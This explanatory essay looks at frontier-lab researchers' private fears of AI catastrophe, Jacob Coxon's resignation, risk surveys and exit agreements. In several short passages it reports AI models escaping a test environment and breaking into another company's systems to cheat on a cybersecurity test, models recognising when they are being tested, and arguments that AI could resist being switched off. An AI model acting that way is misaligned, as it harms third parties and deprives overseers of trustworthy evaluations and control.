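# Private concern among AI researchers, and whether resigning from a frontier lab makes a difference

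## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems believe those systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, but continue to build them. They work at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A common explanation for why they stay is that each expects their own departure to change nothing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, gave a widely read account of their situation in a seven-post thread on X explaining why he left.

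Coxon began by charging that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were racing towards superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He then wrote, in a passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers choose mild wording for reporters to seem reasonable, yet he would "hear the same people express fear privately".

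Coxon gave a different explanation for why such people carry on at each company. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to behave as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon called this a gamble that no private company should launch. He thought agreements between American labs to control the pace had become more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

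In his last post, Coxon addressed colleagues directly. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his closing question, which was whether a lab researcher should carry on quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". He offered speaking up as the alternative to silence, and did not ask anyone to resign.

He also didn't write in any of the seven posts that people stay because leaving would be useless. He came closest to saying so in a TIME interview, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Before resigning, he had discussed the decision with "many" colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course carried serious risks. He said they stayed out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and concluded that "the best thing they can do is put their head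 down" and make their own part of the work as safe as possible.

### Capability, safety and alignment

Work at a frontier lab divides roughly into making models more capable and keeping them from doing harm. Coxon worked on capability, in pretraining. This is the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up general knowledge and skill in the process. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

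Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring what they do and studying their internal workings. It also includes alignment, the effort to make a system's aims and conduct match what people intend. An example of failure came in the summer of 2026, when, according to TIME, OpenAI's models escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They were pursuing a good score by means nobody had asked for.

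With a weak system, developers can usually notice such behaviour and correct it. A superintelligent system might hide it or resist correction, which is why researchers treat alignment as the central problem of superintelligence. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models already recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Coxon also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, there is less time left to solve alignment.

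The line between safety work and capability work is blurry. Nolan writes that executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, since their stronger models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. The distinction still matters for judging a resignation, because losing a capability researcher may slow a lab slightly, while losing a safety researcher may leave it going just as fast with less protection. A worried capability researcher may therefore be discouraged by the thought that leaving would change nothing, while a worried safety researcher may find it reassuring.

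### Coxon as a witness

Many of the best-known people to leave frontier labs with a public warning had worked on safety. Coxon, by contrast, had spent about three years building the capabilities he was warning about, and told TIME that he "definitely" regretted it. His background makes it harder to attribute his alarm to a safety specialist's attachment to the subject, but also makes him less of an authority on the progress of alignment research. He knows at first hand how models become more capable and what colleagues said to him, while his estimate of the danger is a judgement about where those advances will lead.

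The shares Coxon gave up also lend him some credibility, though the details are easy to overstate. Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares that are promised at the start but vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set period of service. Employees who leave forfeit any unvested shares. In many companies the shares vest in instalments, so employees are nearly always waiting for another batch. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic required six months before any shares vested and that he left after four. He gave up shares he was two months from owning, at a company preparing to sell stock to the public at a valuation that reportedly could approach $2 trillion. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

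He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial stake in the industry. But his thread also attacked OpenAI, which was preparing its own public offering, so it went against his financial interest at least as much as it served it.

Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time in which to learn how a company works. Most of his three years at the two companies were at OpenAI, which he described as more guarded, partly because frequent leaks discouraged candid discussion and obscured what executives thought. At Anthropic, he said, people debated the risks openly. The claim about frightened executives rests on his private conversations at the two companies with people he did not name. Axios, whose reporters had spoken to dozens of insiders, took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

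In a statement that many readers of the thread will not have seen, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is consistent with the charge that neither company is acting responsibly only if the irresponsible act is entering the race at all, rather than any particular lapse. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him this way, taking him to mean that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

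Coxon published no documents and described no specific misconduct, so the thread is not whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. Forlini's commentary was otherwise fairly sympathetic, but complained that Coxon had given the public and regulators nothing concrete to act on. That complaint is fair if the thread is an accusation against two companies, but weaker if it is testimony about what colleagues believe. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed his account of those beliefs within about a day.

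### The race argument

The reasoning that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff is called the race argument in this debate. In the basic version, people argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does, and that whoever is in front will have the most say over how safely it happens. They also argue that their own company is more careful than its rivals. They conclude that it should stay in front, even though the work is dangerous, because dropping out would leave the lead to someone worse.

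Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended a version of it. According to 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), he told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make a bad outcome much more likely. Coxon replied, in a question-and-answer session a week after resigning, that believing a race is inevitable helps to cause one. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the contest over self-improving AI, and that OpenAI had dropped other products, including its video generator Sora, to keep up. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe that negotiation could work.

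Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful lab leads, 20 per cent if a careless rival leads, and 2 per cent if everyone agrees to slow down. If dropping out only promotes the rival, the careful lab should stay in. But if dropping out might bring about the agreement, it is the safer choice once the chance of that passes about 56 per cent. If the risk with the rival leading is 12 per cent instead, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The race argument depends on how much safer the careful lab is and on how likely an agreement would be if it stopped. Coxon and Anthropic's leaders disagree most plainly about the prospects for agreement.

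The race argument concerns what a company should do. An employee could accept it and still resign, believing that the company will stay in front without them, or reject it and stay, believing that resigning would not stop the company. The individual decision depends on replaceability, the degree to which a lab can restore a leaver's contribution by hiring or reassigning someone else. People often use the phrase "it's happening anyway" for both ideas, although the race argument implies that participation matters and replaceability implies that it doesn't.

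### Five claims in one

The familiar story of the frightened researcher who stays because leaving is pointless contains at least five claims, any of which could be true or false without settling the rest:

1. Concern about catastrophe is common among people at frontier labs.
2. Much of it is private concern, which researchers either keep to themselves or express in public more mildly than they feel it.
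3. Most of those who are concerned do not act on it.
4. They do not act because they believe that their leaving would change nothing.
5. That belief is correct.

Concern about AI could be common without being hidden. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon alleges that people speak in a different tone to reporters than to one another, which is a narrower charge than secrecy.

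Researchers who stay may also be acting on their concern. They may have moved to safety work or may be arguing with management every week. Coxon himself describes colleagues who are trying to make their work as safe as they can, though he thinks this is insufficient.

The belief that leaving is futile is only one possible reason people stay. They may also stay for their unvested shares, because they accept the race argument, or because they think they do some good where they are. Coxon said that more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there only for the money or had not thought much about the stakes, and either would explain why they stay without a belief that leaving is futile.

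Asking researchers what they think can't settle whether the belief is correct. It may be true of a researcher's work but not of their public statements. A large lab might replace one pretraining researcher within weeks and lose almost no progress, while that person's public reasons for leaving could get well over 100 million views, as Coxon's did. The belief could also be true of each researcher individually but false of two hundred who leave together.

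### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or organising, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on managers because they lose customers or members, but they learn little from it about what went wrong. Voice gives them more information, but it takes more effort than leaving, and managers can ignore it.

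In Nigeria, Hirschman saw a case where more exit did not mean more discipline, contrary to what economists of the time tended to assume. The state railway performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight, and the competition seemed to make matters worse. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most effectively, moved to the roads. Public money covered the railway's losses, so losing their business put no pressure on its managers, who no longer heard their complaints either. Hirschman saw the same pattern in schools. When the parents most concerned about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to fight for improvement.

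If the employees who care most about safety are the first to resign, each departure leaves the lab's remaining staff slightly less inclined to object. For example, Anthropic's founders were internal critics at OpenAI who quit and started a competing company in 2021.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. It does not mean obedience. A loyal member who could plausibly leave has the most influence, because managers have a reason to listen to someone they might lose. A threat to resign has little influence, though, if the company can fill the post by the end of the month.

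Hirschman also considered organisations whose output affects everyone, members or not. A customer who dislikes a brand of soap can switch, but a researcher who thinks a lab endangers the world is no safer after resigning, and so has reason to ask whether the lab will behave worse without them. Hirschman noticed that as such an organisation gets worse, its troubled members may find it harder to leave because they feel they must stay to prevent something worse still. The alternative he described was to resign in protest and keep arguing from outside, combining exit with voice. Coxon did this, though without much confidence in it. "Part of resigning was a feeling of hopelessness about the future," he wrote in the exchange that Slashdot quotes, before urging readers to press for more transparency from AI companies.

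## How worried are the people who build frontier AI?

Coxon described the fears of colleagues he did not name. Readers can check his description against large surveys of AI researchers, but most of the respondents have never worked at a frontier lab. Surveys of lab staff have also been published, but they covered subjects other than catastrophe. Some lab employees have stated their views under their own names. Their statements are direct and often alarming, but they come only from people who chose to speak.

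### Surveys of AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17 per cent, replied. According to Nolan, the typical respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When AI Impacts asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI systems, the typical answer was 10 per cent.

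The rise is illogical if taken literally. Losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction (a war fought with AI-designed weapons is another), so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, and with so few answers to each, the gap could have been chance. But psychologists have found a similar effect on other subjects, where people can picture a disaster more easily when a question describes one way it could happen, and tend to rate it as more likely.

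Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 on a much larger scale, inviting authors from six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 per cent, and gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question.

| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
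| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The gap between 5 and 10 per cent appeared again with several times as many answers, so chance is a poor explanation. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Writers can therefore accurately describe the same survey in quite different ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, gives both the median and the mean from the first row, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the 14.4 per cent mean from the last row.

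Campaigners often prefer another result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the outcome will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The question told respondents to assume that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task, so the figure leaves out any doubt about whether this will happen. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range of 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, because the share varied with the question's wording. About two-thirds of respondents to the same survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, so many were evidently hopeful about AI while also seeing a real chance of disaster.

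The newest survey of researchers measured their policy preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This can't be converted into a probability. A researcher who puts the danger at 2 per cent might well want to slow down, since 2 per cent of everyone alive is about 160 million people. Another who puts it at 20 per cent might oppose slowing for fear of who would take the lead.

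The 2023 survey remains the usual reference for probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first of the three questions to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the researchers surveyed. The models' median was 10 per cent, double the researchers', but the researchers had answered three years earlier, before AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

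### Surveys inside the labs

Anthropic polled its staff on 9–12 August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 American adults. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

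According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), the questions covered what AI would be able to do, how widely it would spread, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and whether people who lost jobs would find new ones. None of them was about catastrophe. Expecting fast progress is part of Coxon's worry, but an employee who expects Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 may be thinking mainly of cures for diseases.

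The poll also included every department, so its respondents were not all researchers. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November; 1,334 is about a quarter of that. For an earlier internal survey in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used its Claude models.

### Lab employees who gave their names

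Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within two hours. In his post, which Axios reproduced, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

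The number got most of the attention, but Hubinger's remark about the plan is probably better evidence, because he knows whether his own field has a plan and has no special knowledge of how the next decade will go. As Stanciuc pointed out, he was describing the state of work he is responsible for.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI systems, posted the next day in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within the next few years. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

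If Marks is right, a survey of all staff would understate how worried the decision-makers are. Anthropic's senior staff may be more worried because they were already worried when they joined, rather than because they learned more as they rose. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People who join a small company early tend to be senior once it has grown to 5,000 employees. If that explains why senior staff are more worried, the pattern might not hold at a lab that recruited differently.

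OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" two days before Coxon resigned. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In that passage, Pachocki was judging whether safety methods were good enough for the pace of development. A chief scientist has far better evidence about that than about the probability of extinction, which he did not estimate there.

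The essay is in slight tension with Coxon's remark that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. Both could be true, since the chief scientist may take the danger more seriously than much of the staff. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a separate essay that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible" if nobody acts to prevent it.

More employees joined in over the following days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid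 all the bad outcomes. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Some figures were far higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 per cent within three years.

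### What a personal probability measures

These numbers express how strongly somebody believes something, and are not measurements. One way to make such a belief precise is to treat it as a bet. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance should think it fair to stake £1 on it for a possible gain of £9. Weather forecasters can show that their probabilities deserve trust by checking that it rained on about one in ten of the days they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, but nobody can build up a similar record on human extinction.

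Hubinger's 10 per cent is therefore a judgement that combines his views on how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether alignment will work by then, and what would happen if it didn't, rather than a measured failure rate like the one an engineer gets from testing a thousand valves. It is good evidence of how worried he is, but much weaker evidence of how worried anyone else should be.

People who give different numbers may also disagree less than they seem to. If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10 per cent over ten years and assume the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is slightly over 1 per cent, and the total reaches 50 per cent after about 66 years. Irving set no time limit on his 50 per cent, so he could agree with Hubinger about the risk in every year and still give a figure five times as high.

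Williams's estimate of 70 per cent assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that he saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought either would cut the risk to 10 per cent. His overall estimate would then be 40 per cent (half of 70 plus half of 10), and a headline that gave 70 per cent without the condition would nearly double it.

Estimates also refer to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That would include disasters that most people survive.

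Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread of estimates, though. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

### Researchers who are less worried

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. He has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe through gradual improvement, much as they did with jet engines. Alignment researchers usually reply that a system could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. They call this idea instrumental convergence. They also object to the jet engine comparison because engineers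 could learn from crashes, while a bad enough failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts on their familiarity with such arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who have never considered the main argument for a higher one. But people who already find the danger plausible could also be more likely to read about it. Even so, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

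Academics have another reason for restraint. Earlier overpromising gave AI researchers a bad name during the "AI winters", and many came to distrust grand predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic who attended a workshop with safety researchers in October 2026, suggests that academics remain somewhat more cautious about speculating. Some nevertheless expect machines to outdo people at all mental work before long, yet carry on much as they always have. A professor who declines to predict a catastrophe may still think one is possible.

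Most people inside the companies may well be optimistic. In February 2026, after an earlier wave of resignations and warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies remained "bullish" about steering the technology without damage to society or large job losses. This was the reporters' impression rather than a count, and it predates the summer's break-ins. People can also be both optimistic and worried. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent puts the chance of survival at 90, and could fairly call themselves an optimist.

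The level of concern probably differs between labs as well. The named warnings came almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic is the worst lab to generalise from because it recruited so many people who were already worried. Meta employees were among the more than 1,000 lab staff who signed a public statement in July 2026 about managing the pace of AI research, but the signatures don't show what share of their colleagues agreed. Anthropic may also be changing, as former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

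### Is it marketing?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are using the warnings to hype their products, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. They say the companies want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit them as the dominant companies.

The claim that the alarm is marketing is a weak account of what individual employees believe. An alignment lead who announces that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence gives investors no obvious reason to buy. Axios answered the critics by pointing out that its sources inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" over several months. If the alarm were marketing, it would also probably be louder in public than in private, but Coxon alleged the reverse.

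Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, answered the charge more bluntly, writing that he would burn his shares "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of getting through alive. He expected a great many colleagues across the industry would do the same. Zeteo questioned whether they would once the company's flotation brought in billions. The doubt is reasonable, because it is easy to say you would make a sacrifice that nobody is asking for. The shares Coxon actually gave up are stronger evidence of sincerity.

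The charge is stronger against the companies. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote that technology firms have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can profit from its staff's sincere fears and also lobby against rules that those fears would seem to justify.

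Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that people at the company believe it, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from being sued later for leaving them out.

### Why nobody knows the share

No published figure gives the proportion of frontier lab staff who are seriously worried about catastrophe. The surveys that include probability estimates mostly sampled academics, who may be more cautious about predictions than lab staff and have not seen the labs' unreleased models. Even if every researcher Grace and colleagues invited had responded, their survey would not have shown what people at OpenAI think.

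The response rate was also low, at about 15 of every 100 researchers invited. If 38 per cent of those who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, that is about six people, with the views of 85 unknown. On arithmetic alone, the true share among the hundred could be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent. The extremes are very unlikely, because most people ignore surveys for reasons such as lack of time, and a high response rate would not necessarily have changed the result. But nobody can tell from the answers alone how much the missing 85 would have changed it.

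The Harvard audience shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. Its members had chosen to attend a public event on existential risk from AI, and they answered an adapted version of the first 2023 question before the event. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

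Replies to a viral thread select people in much the same way. Employees who agreed with Coxon had a reason to post, while those who thought him silly could ignore the thread, or might not want to argue with a colleague in front of millions of strangers. Wang and Marks also described their colleagues, which extends the evidence beyond the people who posted. But people tend to know the views of those they work closely with, and an alignment researcher's close colleagues are probably more worried than the sales team.

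### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would list all the research and engineering staff at the five or so leading labs and draw a random sample from each. About 400 answers per lab would be enough to estimate the share of worried staff to within 5 percentage points, if the people who answered were typical. Answers from 400 out of 450 randomly chosen people would be more informative than answers from 1,300 volunteers, so the organisers should spend their money on following up with people who do not reply.

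The question would have to specify the event, the period and the conditions. One version might be: "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or permanently removes humanity from control of its future, before the end of 2036?" The organisers could ask a random half of the sample to assume that no government or group of companies slows development. Wording alone doubled the median in the AI Impacts surveys, so the organisers should also vary the wording and publish every result.

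An outside body would need to run the survey and keep the individual answers, because employees might not trust their employer with them. It could also make each answer deniable. Suppose the organisers ask whether the respondent puts the risk above 10 per cent, and tell everyone to toss a coin in private first. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so no single yes reveals for certain what that person thinks. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of staff are worried. This method needs roughly four times as many respondents, or more, to be as precise as asking directly.

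The organisers should also record each person's team, seniority and year of joining. Comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year would show whether Marks's pattern comes from seniority or from Anthropic's early recruitment. Comparing teams would test Coxon's account, which would fit the labs as a whole if capability researchers were nearly as worried as alignment researchers. If mostly alignment researchers were worried, he would have generalised from the colleagues most likely to confide in him.

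## Do researchers say less in public than they believe?

Staff who spoke anonymously lend some support to Coxon's charge that people at the labs tone down their fears for reporters. According to Slashdot, an employee of a leading AI company told CNN that they lay awake at night, afraid of what AI could do to people. Another researcher, who had recently left a different company, said people often discussed the danger at Silicon Valley parties and that most people there would admit "some chance of it killing everyone".

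Researchers may say less than they believe for any of four reasons. A contract may forbid them to speak, or they may fear losing their job or their managers' trust. They may wrongly think that few colleagues share their worry and not want to stand out. Or they may have decided that speaking would do no good. These reasons often overlap, but they call for different remedies. For example, a researcher released from a contract may still be afraid of their manager, and a law against retaliation won't persuade someone who thinks nobody is listening.

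### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a passage by Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who obtained a copy. She wrote that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

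Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Futurism, quoting Piper, described that equity as probably worth millions of dollars. Companies commonly offer departing employees extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take away compensation that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported.

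The threat was in the termination papers. Under one letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's follow-up report, departing employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the occasional sales where staff sold their units for cash. Because the company was private, someone it excluded might hold units worth a fortune and have no way to sell them.

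Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had not promised to keep the agreement secret, he was free to discuss it, and he did so online. Piper's first report followed in mid-May.

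Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. In April 2023, Altman had signed company papers that, according to Vox, gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that he did know, but executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signatures prove only that he had the chance to know. In an April 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman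 "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticism unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

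Outsiders still couldn't tell who remained bound, because anyone still bound was forbidden to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to get round this with a public spreadsheet of former employees. People who were free to criticise the company could have their entry updated, which shortened the list of those who might still be bound.

The episode affects how much anyone can infer from quiet departures before May 2024. William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when people asked why. By July he was giving interviews in which he compared the company to the builders of the Titanic. He may have had other reasons to wait, but a researcher counting public criticisms that spring would have recorded him as having no complaint.

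### What the labs allow now

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing dangerous models, that any non-disparagement clause it used could not prevent someone from raising a safety concern or revealing that the clause existed.

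Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have promised anything so specific. Meta enforced such a clause in March 2025. It cited the severance agreement of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, and persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting a memoir critical of the company.

Coxon's case suggests that bans on criticism no longer explain much silence at OpenAI or Anthropic. He attacked both companies in a thread on the day he resigned, while still holding OpenAI shares. Under OpenAI's terms before May 2024, the thread could have cost him those shares.

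Confidentiality agreements still restrict what evidence researchers can disclose. A researcher who is free to call a company reckless may be forbidden to reveal the test result that led them to think so. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories offered few details, and Forlini made the same complaint about Coxon two years later. The agreements are partly responsible for that lack of detail.

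A California law has loosened this a little since January 2026 by forbidding frontier developers to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to officials or managers. The law doesn't cover posts on X, and it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it might well not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

### Fear without a contract

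The signatures on the June 2024 letter are a small piece of evidence that current employees are afraid to speak publicly. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name, while all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. OpenAI's exit terms don't explain this, because they applied only to people who left and the company had dropped them the month before. Four people is a tiny sample, but they were willing to sign, so they presumably withheld their names because they were worried about their jobs or their standing.

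Besides the obvious risk of dismissal, researchers who speak candidly may lose permission to speak publicly. Large companies decide which employees may talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and they tend to choose people they trust not to produce an alarming headline. Researchers who want to keep that permission learn to soften their language. They might say "self-exfiltration" in an interview but tell a friend that the model could escape from the data centre. Nothing in the interview is false, but it leaves listeners less worried than the researcher is. A safety researcher who hopes to persuade an executive to delay a release may also keep quiet, for fear that speaking out would mark the whole safety team as troublemakers.

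How much researchers risk by speaking publicly probably depends on the lab. Hubinger backed Coxon in front of millions of people and continued to lead alignment science at Anthropic. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account, and their dismissal may have made their former colleagues more careful.

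### Private views and guesses about colleagues

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when social or material pressure leads them to express a view in public that differs from their private one. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described people as weighing three things when they decide what to say: the effect on the outcome, the reward or punishment from other people, and the satisfaction of being honest. One voice among thousands rarely changes the outcome, so the choice usually comes down to the other two. Someone may therefore stay quiet about a matter of life and death to avoid a fairly small embarrassment, because the only benefit of speaking seems to be a clear conscience.

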